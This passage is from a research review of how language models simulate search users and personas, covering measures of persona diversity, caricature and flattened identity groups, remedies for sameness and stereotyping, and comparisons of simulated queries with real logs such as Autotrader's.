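- Uniformity: drop random points into the space that the personas occupy. If the personas sit in tight clumps, the random points land in the gaps, far from any persona, while the personas lie close to one another. The score is about 0.5 for a natural scatter and approaches 1 for clumps.
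- Complexity: estimate how many independent ways people vary, from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If everyone lay along a line, doubling the distance would double the neighbours, and on a flat surface it would quadruple them.

Coverage measures, for each real person, whether the simulator produced anyone similar. BloomIntent's comparison with search logs did not check in this direction, from real to simulated.

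The table shows results for four of the models. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level a persona specified (low, neutral or high) and the model's score on that trait. The gap is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the "high" and "low" personas divided by the typical spread of scores within each group.

| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Fidelity | Gap |
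|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model came close to the real population on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the middle answer 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her would have ranked best on uniformity and complexity alone, but its varied population hardly overlapped with real people.

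The models that followed their personas most faithfully produced the most polarised populations. All models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of at least 7.7. The simplest way to keep every "high" extravert above every "low" one is to push both groups to the ends of the scale. Xiao and colleagues called the result caricature on the project page for an earlier version of the paper. A large gap can come from averages that are too far apart or from too little variety within each group, and the statistic doesn't separate these causes.

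Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with ordinary differences between human groups, for which a d of 2 counts as huge. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the "high" and "low" groups differ in the trait itself and so should be far apart. If personality scores follow a bell curve, the highest- and lowest-scoring thirds of real people differ by a d of about 4. The faithful models' gaps are still two to three times that.

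On the moral dilemmas, the opposite seems to have happened, with a persona's political leaning explaining at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. Some models' answers barely varied at all, and on 17 of the 131 dilemmas all of Qwen3-4B's personas gave the same answer. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these dilemmas, so politics may have little effect on real people's answers too. But the result contradicts the statement on the earlier project page that the remaining variety follows demographic categories.

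The self-introductions show which of a persona's attributes a model mentions when it has room to write. On average, 89% of them mentioned the persona's gender, 86% its country, 57% its politics, 30% its age and 23% its social class. The figure for gender may be too high, because the method looks for keywords, and one of those for male personas is "he" followed by a space. Unless the software also checks where each word begins, it counts "the" as a mention of gender. The low figure for class is less of a problem than it looks, since real people seldom state their class when they introduce themselves. Class still matters for search, though, because it affects what a honeymooning couple can afford.

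When Xiao and colleagues raised the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity hardly grew and the clumping got worse. Projects like Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk's million simulated buyers, which all came from one model, may have the same problem. Turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning also made little difference.

Most of the eight models Xiao and colleagues tested are small, and none is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. More capable models may not solve the problem, though. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models, some proprietary, with the results of earlier studies of people. The models' average scores fell between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer and larger models were not reliably better.

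### Caricature and flattened groups

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) was the first study to measure caricature in simulated people. It had GPT-4 write forum posts and interview answers as 15 personas, such as "a Hispanic person" or "an 80-year-old", with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic. It defined caricature by two properties, individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that a classifier can distinguish the persona's posts on a topic from those of an unspecified "person". Exaggeration is scored on a scale where 0 means that a post resembles what an unspecified person writes about the topic, and 1 means that it resembles what the persona writes when given no topic.

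In posts about computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about the devices when simulating an unspecified person, but about identity and activism when simulating a non-binary person. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad, uncontroversial topics like health than for narrow ones, and it fell when Cheng and colleagues made the health topic more specific in steps.

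The score misses some stereotypes. The persona "woman" scored low, yet one of its posts praised a new vacuum cleaner for making housework easier. Cheng and colleagues also had no posts by real members of the groups, so they could show that the personas differed from the default, but not that they differed from it more than real people do.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) added a comparison with human answers. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as if they belonged to a different group. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in free text, 100 times for each identity.

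The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity and measure, which corresponds to the shrinking first term of the formula. When Wang and colleagues sorted each answer into one of five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of them across 100 answers.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models can portray a group more as outsiders imagine it than as its members describe it. Online text rarely identifies its author, so a passage that names a group may well come from an outsider. They tested answers about what it is like to belong to a group in America, using six measures on each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.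 The effect disappeared on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, where real groups also differed little.

Bias can enter when personas are generated, before a model plays any of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models. The simplest kind had only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. In the next three kinds, a model added more detail each time, first facts like income, then tastes and politics, and finally a free description. The researchers asked personas of every kind the same questions about elections and more than 500 other matters.

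The more of a persona a model had written, the further the persona's answers drifted from those of real people. With the fullest descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B simulated a Democratic win in every US state in 2024. Fuller personas also leaned towards a more expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and towards *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no survey of real car buyers, so the car result shows that the description changed the answer but not which answer was right. They found that the descriptions were full of words like "love", "proud" and "community" and had little about hardship. A simulator that used them might produce too many searches for eco-friendly villas and too few for refundable deposits.

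A developer is unlikely to notice such problems by reading personas one at a time. Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *The Impostor is Among Us*, showed 54 laypeople ten personas written by experts and ten by GPT-4o. They found GPT-4o's personas more informative and consistent, but also more stereotypical. A consistent persona is reassuring, but real people are often inconsistent.

### How much of this applies to queries

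All of these studies used questionnaires, forum posts, interview answers or self-introductions, and none asked a model for search queries. A query is only a few words long, which leaves less room for a persona to talk about itself.

There is direct evidence that queries suffer from sameness, in GPT-3.5's narrow range of rewordings and BloomIntent's many duplicates.

There is little evidence on stereotyping in search, and it is mixed. The "amiable" and "sociable" poets in BASES behaved like caricatures, but in Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk's pilot almost none of the variation in wording came from differences between buyers. A better test would apply the formula to real and simulated queries from the same groups. Abu Onq and colleagues have suitable real data from their 64 participants, but they used it to imitate individuals.

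### Remedies for sameness

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely output, adds little variety when one answer is far more likely than the others. A model gives every possible next word a score, and the ratio between the probabilities of the top two is e raised to the power of (score gap ÷ temperature). In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap was about 14. At a temperature of 1, the second answer would appear about once in 1.2 million calls, and at 2, the highest setting available, about once in 1,100. A 70/30 split between the two answers would need a temperature near 17.

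Longer outputs have more points at which they can vary, but the variation soon turns into noise. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, its share of unusual word sequences matched people's only at 1.4, by which point it was writing nonsense. Even then, it was less varied than people on the measures of meaning. *PRISM* (2026) attributes the loss of variety partly to the training data and the model's weights, not just to how software samples the output.

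Asking for several outputs in one call produces much more variety than making separate requests. The model can see what it has already written, and a good list doesn't repeat items. Zhang and colleagues compared separate requests, a request for a list of five, and their own method, which asks for five outputs with the probability of each. The first three rows of the table show 100 minus the mean pairwise similarity as a percentage, averaged over several models. The last row shows how varied people found the jokes, on a scale from 1 to 4.

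| | Separate requests | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, rated by people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, most of the gain comes from asking for a list, and adding probabilities helps little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for factual questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possibilities if asked only for a list and 87% if also asked for probabilities. A developer could reasonably start with a plain list and keep it short, since Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality falls when a list gets too long. A list reduces sameness but doesn't remove it, since BloomIntent asks for ten personas and their queries together and still produces duplicates.

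Asking a model for a list of personas can skew estimates of performance. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for a list tends towards an even spread of different items, but real needs are not evenly spread. A list of ten personas may include one bargain hunter and one luxury traveller even if bargain hunters are nine times as common. Writing personas side by side might also lead a model to exaggerate their differences, but Zhang and colleagues tested poems, stories and jokes, so their results can't show whether this happens with personas.

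Asking a model to estimate proportions directly can be more accurate than counting the answers of simulated personas. On 100 survey questions, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play 100 personas per question and counted the answers, which misplaced 46% of the probability compared with the real survey. When they instead asked GPT-4o once, without personas, what share of the population would give each answer, the error fell to 22%. If a developer needs to know how many people who type *Hawaii honeymoon* want reviews, asking for an estimate may therefore be better than counting personas. But the survey questions had five fixed answers, while the possible goals behind a query have no fixed list, and 22% is still a large error.

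When a test needs a separate output from each persona, Jang and colleagues suggest changing the wording of the question and the order of the options with each call. This cut the error by 21%. For generating queries, the equivalent would be to reword the persona's backstory with each call.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports the test closest to a simulated user, in which models played people being urged to give to charity. With ordinary prompting, the simulated donations differed from the real ones. When the models instead wrote several possible replies with probabilities at each turn and software picked one, the donations came closer to the real amounts, and some simulated people changed their minds or refused. Their language was still more complex than real people's.

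Base models avoid part of the problem because they haven't been through the later training. In Jang and colleagues' tests of three model families, the average error was 0.19 to 0.20 for base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the assistants made from them. Base models still failed on two of the five distributions, however, and according to Xiao and colleagues, a prompt alone can't reliably make them follow a persona. A developer would have to give them real queries to continue from, and many developers don't have any.

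### Remedies for stereotype

Making the output more random does not reduce stereotyping. If simulated students mention price 95% of the time because the model associates students with poverty, a list of ten students will still consist mostly of poor ones. Reducing the stereotyping requires changing the information about the person in the prompt.

One option is to leave out demographic labels where they aren't needed. Wang and colleagues compared how many different answers models gave when prompted with labels like "Black woman", Myers-Briggs personality types, political leanings, star signs or short descriptions of a person's life, such as having a cat named George. Every model could give its widest range of answers without the demographic labels. The short descriptions usually produced the most variety, partly because the models repeated details from them in their answers. If the same happens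 in queries, irrelevant details such as the cat's name will turn up in searches for hotels. BloomIntent's habits and preferences are therefore a sounder starting point than age and race for a developer who wants variety and has no particular interest in comparing groups.

When the group does matter, a name may work better than a label. Wang and colleagues found that the models' answers were often closer to those of real Black Americans when the prompt gave a name distinctive of the group, such as Darnell Pierre, than when it said "Black man". This may be because people write under their own names, whereas a label often comes from someone else. Names helped less with white personas, and a name can't show that someone is blind.

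Longer personas might also help, but the evidence conflicts. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which personas based on a whole life story reproduced a population's variety more accurately than personas based on a few demographic facts. Li and colleagues' personas, however, got worse as they got longer. One difference is that some of the life-story research used interviews with real people, whereas Li and colleagues had models invent the extra detail, which reflects the models' own assumptions about a typical life.

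The relevance of a persona's details also seems to matter more than its length. Lin and colleagues studied simulated users who start with the same short persona and then use two different versions of a product. A 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete when he talks to a technical fitness coach and someone who rarely exercises when he talks to a gentler one. The model fills in what the persona leaves open, so the two versions are tested on different people. Adding facts that bear directly on the test reduced this drift, while adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse. In a persona for a honeymoon search, the budget and the nut allergy would matter more than the childhood in Ohio.

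Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that making the topic more specific is an easier way to reduce stereotyping. When the topic is just "travel", the model has only the persona's identity to write about, whereas a ten-day trip in May with a fixed budget gives it a specific problem to work on. Of the remedies for stereotyping, this one fits query simulation most easily, because a detailed backstory already narrows the topic.

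### What each failure hides in a search evaluation

Mode collapse makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose a developer runs ten personas 100 times each, and the search system satisfies 70% of the 1,000 queries. If the queries were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If each persona wrote the same query every time, the test would contain only ten distinct queries, and the margin would be about 28 points. Such a test misses failures on unusual needs, which developers are also least likely to think of themselves.

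Stereotyping distorts comparisons between groups. Take the retirees and students again, and suppose that the system satisfies 90% of queries that mention price and 60% of the rest:

| | Real queries | Simulated queries |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees satisfied | 69% | 61.5% |
| Students satisfied | 72% | 88.5% |
| Everyone | 70.5% | 75% |

The developer sees a 27-point gap when the real gap is 3 points, and may spend months improving the system for retirees. Checking the overall score against real users wouldn't give much warning, because the simulated score is only 4.5 points too high.

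A stereotyped simulator can also leave out a group's ordinary queries. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 speak as a person with impaired vision, it brought up eyesight even in an answer about immigration. A simulator with the same tendency would have a blind couple search for *Hawaii hotels for blind guests* and *Maui beaches with audio guides*. A real blind couple would also want to know what the weather is like in May and which island has the cheapest flights. Suppose the AI search system answers the weather question with a chart that screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud, can't interpret. The test would miss this problem because the couple's accessibility queries return plain text, and only sighted personas, who can read the chart, ask about the weather.

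A developer can close this gap by giving every group, including blind couples, the same list of everyday needs and keeping a separate list of needs specific to each group.

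## How simulated queries differ from real search logs

Search logs allow a more direct check on a simulator than questionnaires or interviews do, because researchers can compare simulated queries with ones that people typed. Few researchers have done this, and the size of the difference they found depends on how they measured it and whose queries they counted as real.

### Ways to measure the gap

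The simplest comparison uses surface statistics, such as average length, the share of queries that are questions, or the share that contain "I" or "my". A developer can use these to decide what to fix. For example, if the simulated queries are four times as long as the real ones, the prompt that generates them probably needs a length limit. But two sets of queries can match on every such statistic and still cover different topics.

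To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings, the kind of number lists with which BloomIntent groups similar intents. Each query becomes a point, and the real and simulated queries form two clouds. One measure of how far apart two distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of one set that is of kind x, and Q(x) is the share of the other. Swapping the two sets changes the result, so researchers often add both directions to get the symmetric KL divergence:

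sKL = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

Suppose that 70% of real queries are short and 30% long, while 10% of simulated queries are short and 90% long:

- Real against simulated: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) = 1.03
- Simulated against real: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) = 0.79
- sKL = 1.03 + 0.79, or about 1.83 before rounding

Two identical distributions score 0, and there is no upper limit.

Embeddings don't fall into two kinds, so researchers first fit a smooth shape to each cloud. One such shape is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. It has a centre and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the points lie closer together. For two of these shapes, the symmetric divergence works out as:

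sKL = (κ₁ − κ₂)(A₁ − A₂) + (1 − c)(A₁κ₂ + A₂κ₁)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the centres, which is 1 when they coincide, and A, which rises with κ, is how closely each cloud's points gather around its centre. The first part is zero if the clouds are equally spread out, and the second is zero if they have the same centre. The measure compares only the centres and the spreads, so the score can be low even if real queries fall into ten clumps and simulated ones into three.

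Another approach is to train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell real queries from simulated ones. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen simulated query a higher "simulated" score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every simulated query scores higher than every real one. A discriminator can detect differences that nobody thought to measure. However, it may rely on something trivial, such as a full stop at the end of every simulated query, and an AUC near 0.5 may only mean that the classifier is weak.

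Developers can also send simulated and real queries to a search engine and measure how many results they share. If *Hawaii honeymoon packages* and *Hawaii honeymoon deals* bring up the same ten pages, the difference in wording doesn't matter for that engine, though it may for another. For an AI search system, the comparison needs a baseline that shows how much the results vary when the same query is repeated. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews changed more between two runs of the same query than ordinary search results did.

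In *Validating Search Query Simulations*, Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026) drew on 24 earlier papers to build a taxonomy of measures for comparing simulated queries with real ones. It has two main branches. Indistinguishability measures assess whether simulated queries look like real ones, using surface statistics, similarity of wording or meaning, and human judgements. Performance approximation measures assess whether they lead to the same outcomes, such as similar scores, the same ranking of systems or the same retrieved pages.

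Kruff and colleagues then computed many of the measures on four datasets to see which ones duplicate one another. Scores such as nDCG, precision and recall had an average correlation of 0.77, so reporting several of them adds little. Measures of query similarity had a correlation of 0.47 with one another and 0.41 with measures of shared results. They therefore recommend choosing measures from both branches. Their analysis shows which measures overlap but not which ones best predict whether an evaluation can be trusted. It also compared one simulated query with one real query at a time, so it can't show whether a set of simulated queries leaves something out.

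### Precision and coverage

Suppose that people who type *Hawaii honeymoon* have ten different needs, including packages, reviews, weather and flights. A simulator writes 100 queries, and all of them are rewordings of the request for packages. A best-match score like the one for BloomIntent reflects only their precision, which is perfect, and not their coverage, which is poor:

- Precision (the share of simulated queries that match a real need): 100 out of 100, or 100%
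- Coverage (the share of real needs that some simulated query matches): 1 out of 10, or 10%

A discriminator would detect this problem. If each real need is equally common, one that labels every query about packages as simulated has an AUC of 0.95, even though each query looks authentic on its own. The developer couldn't tell from the AUC alone whether the queries were badly worded or too narrow.

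Coverage can also be measured as a share of searches instead of a share of needs. If 60% of real searches are for packages, the same 100 queries cover 60% of searches. Counting needs is more useful for finding failures, and counting searches for estimating how satisfied users are.

Both measures depend on choices unrelated to the simulator. A looser definition of a match raises both, and generating more queries raises coverage. A small log lowers precision because it can miss real needs that the simulated queries express. Coverage figures for two simulators are therefore comparable only if both generated the same number of queries and were tested against the same log with the same match threshold.

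### Car searches at Autotrader

The most detailed comparison with a live log comes from Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, wanted to train a parser, a model that turns a typed request for a car into the filters of a search form. Autotrader funded the work and employs most of the team. They started from intents recorded when people used the site's filters, such as a make, a maximum price and a distance. Six language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a query for each intent they received, using nine types of prompt:

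- A plain prompt with the intent and an instruction to express it faithfully.
- A personality prompt, which sets each of five traits to high, low or neutral and translates it into wording. For example, an agreeable person makes polite requests.
- An adjective prompt, which suggests words like "reliable" or "sleek".
- A syntax prompt, which asks for a form such as a noun phrase, bare keywords or a question, in proportions from a 2008 study of Yahoo searches.
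- Four prompts that combine personality, adjectives and syntax in different ways.
- A demographic prompt, which gives a British location and 3 to 15 characteristics of its residents.

Each model used the same intents for all nine prompts, so the prompts can be compared fairly. The intents differed from model to model, which makes differences between the models harder to interpret.

The prompts produced 118,098 synthetic queries, which Ventirozos and colleagues compared with two sets written by people. The first set contains 1,214 queries by nine annotators. For 1,058 of these, the annotators paraphrased a card describing someone's car search, with the list of filters beside it. For the other 156, they wrote whatever they liked and then entered the same request on the website. The second set contains 15,304 production queries that real shoppers typed into a test version of Autotrader's natural-language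 search during one month.

| | Synthetic | Annotators | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 17.6 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| Median words | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Queries of at most two words | 0.9% | 0.4% | 47.3% |
| Queries of at most four words | 4.0% | 2.7% | 70.9% |
| Average number of filters expressed | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Typical production queries were *BMW 330i*, *electric corsa* and *wheelchair accessible*. Almost a fifth were a single word, and 83% had no limiting word such as "under" or "within". Length alone identifies most of the synthetic queries. A rule that labels every query longer than four words as synthetic has an AUC of 0.83.

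The difference in length has at least two causes. First, the models were given intents from people who used a filter form, where adding a sixth condition takes one click, and few shoppers would type out six conditions. A developer could reduce this part of the gap by starting from simpler intents. Second, the wording differs: the annotators expressed about as many filters as real shoppers but used three times as many words. The filter counts in the table cover only the 23 filters that the test version recognises, and the production figure depends on how the search engine itself interpreted the queries.

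The annotators probably wrote longer queries because of the task. When they worked from cards, they had to check that their query covered every condition, and these queries averaged 15.0 words, compared with 9.5 for the queries they wrote freely. Of all the annotators' queries, 58.7% contained a first-person word, compared with 5.2% of production queries. Real shoppers may also have typed short queries out of habit, which could fade as the search tool improves.

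### Which prompts came closer

Ventirozos and colleagues measured the symmetric KL divergence between each prompt's queries and each set of human queries. They also trained a separate parser on each prompt's queries and tested it on the annotators' queries. They scored the parsers with F1, which combines the share of a parser's filters that were correct with the share of the correct filters it found. The table shows seven of the nine prompts. Lower divergence is better, but values can't be compared between the two divergence columns.

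| Prompt | Average words | Distance to production queries | Distance to card-based queries | Parser F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.3 | 902 | 321 | 76.0 |
| Personality | 20.8 | 927 | 282 | 78.0 |
| Adjectives | 16.5 | 945 | 319 | 77.7 |
| Syntax | 15.7 | 842 | 287 | 76.9 |
| Personality and syntax | 17.1 | 822 | 270 | 79.1 |
| All three | 17.3 | 813 | 265 | 79.6 |
| Demographics | 18.9 | 894 | 277 | 79.2 |

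Used on its own, the personality prompt made the queries less like real traffic. They became over five words longer, and more of them contained "I" or "my". Both traits are more typical of annotators' queries than of shoppers' searches, so a developer who has only annotators' queries for comparison may mistake the prompt's output for realistic queries.

Adding syntax to the prompt brought the queries closer to real traffic in all four comparisons, whatever else the prompt contained. Ventirozos and colleagues attribute this to shorter queries with fewer grammatical words. That is true when syntax is added to personality, but the syntax prompt alone produced slightly longer queries than the plain prompt.

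Another possible explanation is that the syntax prompt alone made the queries slightly more varied but hardly moved them towards what shoppers typically type. The concentration κ, which is lower when queries are more varied, was 3,869 for the plain prompt, 3,691 for the syntax prompt and 2,407 for production queries. Putting these values into the divergence formula above, with the embedding model's standard 3,072 dimensions, gives a cosine of about 0.81 between the synthetic and real centres for both prompts.

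Even the prompt that combined all three ingredients reduced the distance to production queries by only about 10%. Its queries still averaged more than 17 words, and 88% contained a word that sets a limit, such as "under", compared with 17% of production queries.

Prompts whose queries were closer to the card-based human queries tended to train better parsers. Across the nine prompts, the rank correlation between that distance and the parser's F1 was −0.917. For distance to human queries from production, the correlation was only −0.350, which could easily be chance with nine data points.

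This is less surprising given that 87% of the parsers' test queries were card-based, since a parser tends to do well on a test that resembles its training queries. Nobody scored the parsers on production queries, because these have no checked answers. The strong correlation therefore doesn't establish which parser would serve shoppers best, and resemblance to real traffic may still be useful despite the weak correlation.

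The 156 freely written queries ranked the nine prompts by distance almost exactly as the 15,304 production queries did, with one of 36 pairs in the opposite order. The card-based queries reversed nine pairs. For developers who have no log, a small set of requests that people make up for themselves may therefore be more useful for choosing a prompt than a larger set written to a specification, even though the free queries were twice as long as real ones.

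### Faithfulness and the leaking persona

A simulated query can also differ from the intent it was written to express. A faithful query keeps every condition of its intent and adds none. To find unfaithful queries, Ventirozos and colleagues looked for ones that no parser could handle. They trained 10 parsers three times each and tested them on 9,000 synthetic queries. There were 927 queries that all 30 runs got at least partly wrong. Three language models then judged whether each of these was faithful, and at least two of the three flagged 345 of the 927 (37%) as unfaithful.

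The overall error rate of the synthetic queries is unknown, because only 927 of the 9,000 were checked. Those were the hardest tenth of the test, so one would expect more mistakes among them. Dividing 345 by 9,000 gives 3.8%, but that assumes the other 8,073 queries had no mistakes. Some of them could have had mistakes that the parsers handled correctly. If the models often left out the sort order, for example, the parsers could have learned to guess it.

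The judges were also too strict. One of the researchers checked 100 of the 927 queries without seeing the judges' verdicts, then re-examined those where all three judges had disagreed with the researcher's first verdict. The researcher ended up counting 25 unfaithful queries, compared with the judges' 40. Agreement rose from 72% to 83% after the second check, but partly because the researcher only revisited disagreements.

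Dropped conditions were the most common problem. Signs of them appeared in 57% of the judges' explanations for flagging a query, compared with 16% for added conditions and 7% for reversed ones. In one reversal, a minimum price of £500 became "under £500".

Queries written with the demographic prompt sometimes included details from the persona that were not in the intent. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster" for an intent that specified no location or price. The town and the interest in low prices came from the persona. An AI search system tested with this query would list Volvos near Doncaster, and a judge working from the original intent might mark it down for leaving out the rest of the country.

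The prompts that made queries more realistic also seem to have made them less faithful. Among the 927 hard queries, the judges flagged 42% of those from the prompt that combined personality, adjectives and syntax, compared with 28% of those from the personality prompt. The noun-phrase and keyword styles had the highest rates, at 43% and 42%. These styles leave out small words that often determine what a condition means in a car search. Without "under", for example, "£8,000" could be a minimum, a maximum or an exact price.

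Real shoppers leave out conditions too. Someone who wants an electric Corsa for less than £15,000 may type *electric corsa* and look at the prices afterwards. A simulated query that omits the price can therefore be realistic even though it leaves out part of the intent it was generated from. The developer has to decide whether the judge should hold the system to a condition that the query never mentioned. One option is to record each condition as stated or unstated, and require only the stated ones for a correct answer. The developer could then use the unstated ones to test whether the system asks a sensible question or offers a range of prices.

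### Predicting a user's next query

*Sim4IA-Bench* compares simulated queries with those of individual users rather than a whole population. It contains 160 sessions from CORE, a search engine for open-access research papers. Given the beginning of a session, a simulator generates ten predictions of the user's next query. Three teams submitted 62 sets of predictions, which cover 70 of the sessions. Their methods included language models with and without personas, rules, and people writing queries by hand.

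The benchmark uses four measures. Semantic similarity compares the meaning of each guess with the real next query. Result overlap is the share of the top ten papers that the guess and the real query have in common. Redundancy measures how many words the ten guesses share with one another. The Rank-Diversity Score combines accuracy with variety. It adds 1 ÷ rank for each guess whose similarity to the real query is at least 0.7, and multiplies the total by one minus the redundancy:

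- Ten near-copies that are all close to the real query, with a redundancy of 0.9: (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10) × 0.1 = 0.29
- Ten varied guesses, of which only the first is close, with a redundancy of 0.2: 1 × 0.8 = 0.80

The varied simulator ranks higher, although only one of its guesses was good. This ranking is reasonable if the aim is to represent what different people might do next, but less so if the aim is to imitate one person.

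The rule-based simulator, which stayed close to the user's previous query, scored well on both similarity and result overlap, but its guesses were highly redundant. Large language models without special training and people writing by hand came about equally close in meaning to the real queries, and both offered more varied guesses. Models fine-tuned (trained further) for the task were slightly less similar to the real queries, and some tended to repeat earlier query patterns.

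These results are limited because each session records only one next query, so a guess that another user might well have typed counts as wrong. The organisers also kept only sessions with at least three reformulations, which leaves out most ordinary searching. Sessions in the main task average 5.2 queries, compared with 1.7 in the human web search logs cited in *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026).

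In another part of the benchmark, simulators had to predict what a person would say next to a conversational system. Most of the predictions still read like search queries and were less wordy than conversation. The models had the opposite problem at Autotrader, where they wrote too much for a search box. The right length depends on where people are typing, so a prompt has to specify the setting.

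### What counts as a real query in AI search

Real queries to ordinary web search engines are short. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an analysis of about 15 million queries to Microsoft's MSN search, in which the average query had 2.4 words and 90.3% had fewer than five. The main AI search systems have no comparable public log, so evidence on how people query them comes from several partial sources.

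According to Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* (2026), the average query in AI Mode, its conversational search, is three times as long as a traditional search query. If traditional queries have two to four words, AI Mode queries would have about six to twelve. Google doesn't publish the distribution of query lengths, and both short and long queries are growing.

The best public evidence for a deployed system comes from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 200,000 queries from people who had agreed to share them. Queries averaged 17.0 words in Asta's paper finder and 37.0 in its question-answering tool, compared with 5.4 on Semantic Scholar, the institute's traditional search engine. Some users pasted in whole paragraphs of a draft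 and asked about them.

Keyword queries such as *piracetam efficacy* were still the most common style in both Asta tools, even among experienced users. The averages are high because of a small number of very long queries. If nine in ten queries had five words and the tenth had 125, the mean would be 17. A simulator that always wrote 17-word queries would match that mean but not the length of almost any real query.

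People write longer prompts to general chatbots. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 words. The chatbots rewrote them into shorter web queries, almost all with fewer than 10 to 15 words, and typically sent two to four per prompt.

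An AI search system handles both queries that people write and queries that the system writes. Testing the whole system requires simulating the first kind, while testing only the search engine behind it requires queries of the second kind. A log of the system's queries doesn't show how people write.

"Agentic Search in the Wild," by Ning and colleagues, analyzes 14.44 million real requests that software agents, not people, sent to a research search service. The agents' average query length ranged from 7.6 words for fact-finding to 12.7 for questions that required reasoning. Only 48% of their sessions consisted of a single query, compared with 78% in human logs. In longer sessions, about a third of the steps repeated the previous query almost word for word. On average, 54% of the new words in a follow-up query had already appeared in the retrieved pages. Simulated people calibrated on this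 log would keep searching longer than real people do.

The prompts in *Search Arena* were written by 11,650 people who visited a website that shows answers from two anonymous AI systems side by side and lets users vote for the better one. The prompts averaged 57.1 words. Factual lookups made up 19.3% of them and averaged 17.2 words, while the rest averaged 66.7. By contrast, Ning and colleagues classified 89% of the agents' multi-query sessions as fact-finding. People who come to compare AI systems may ask harder questions than they would type into a search box, so prompts to an ordinary product may differ in both length and mix of intents.

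Simulated queries can also be compared with prompts from laboratory studies. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), participants who used language models to look for research data wrote prompts averaging 21.8 words in one task and 33.5 in the other. The same people can therefore write prompts about 50% longer when given a different task. Their prompts also got shorter as the sessions went on, so a simulator based on first prompts would make later prompts too long.

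| Who wrote the queries | Average words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People using MSN search | 2.4 | *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* |
| Shoppers on Autotrader | 4.8 | Ventirozos and colleagues |
| Semantic Scholar users | 5.4 | Haddad and colleagues |
| Software agents | 7.6–12.7 | Ning and colleagues |
| Annotators writing car searches freely | 9.5 | Ventirozos and colleagues |
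| Annotators writing from cards | 15.0 | Ventirozos and colleagues |
| Asta users looking for papers | 17.0 | Haddad and colleagues |
| Laboratory participants looking for data | 21.8–33.5 | *Data Discovery using LLMs* |
| Asta users asking questions | 37.0 | Haddad and colleagues |
| Volunteers comparing AI systems | 57.1 | *Search Arena* |

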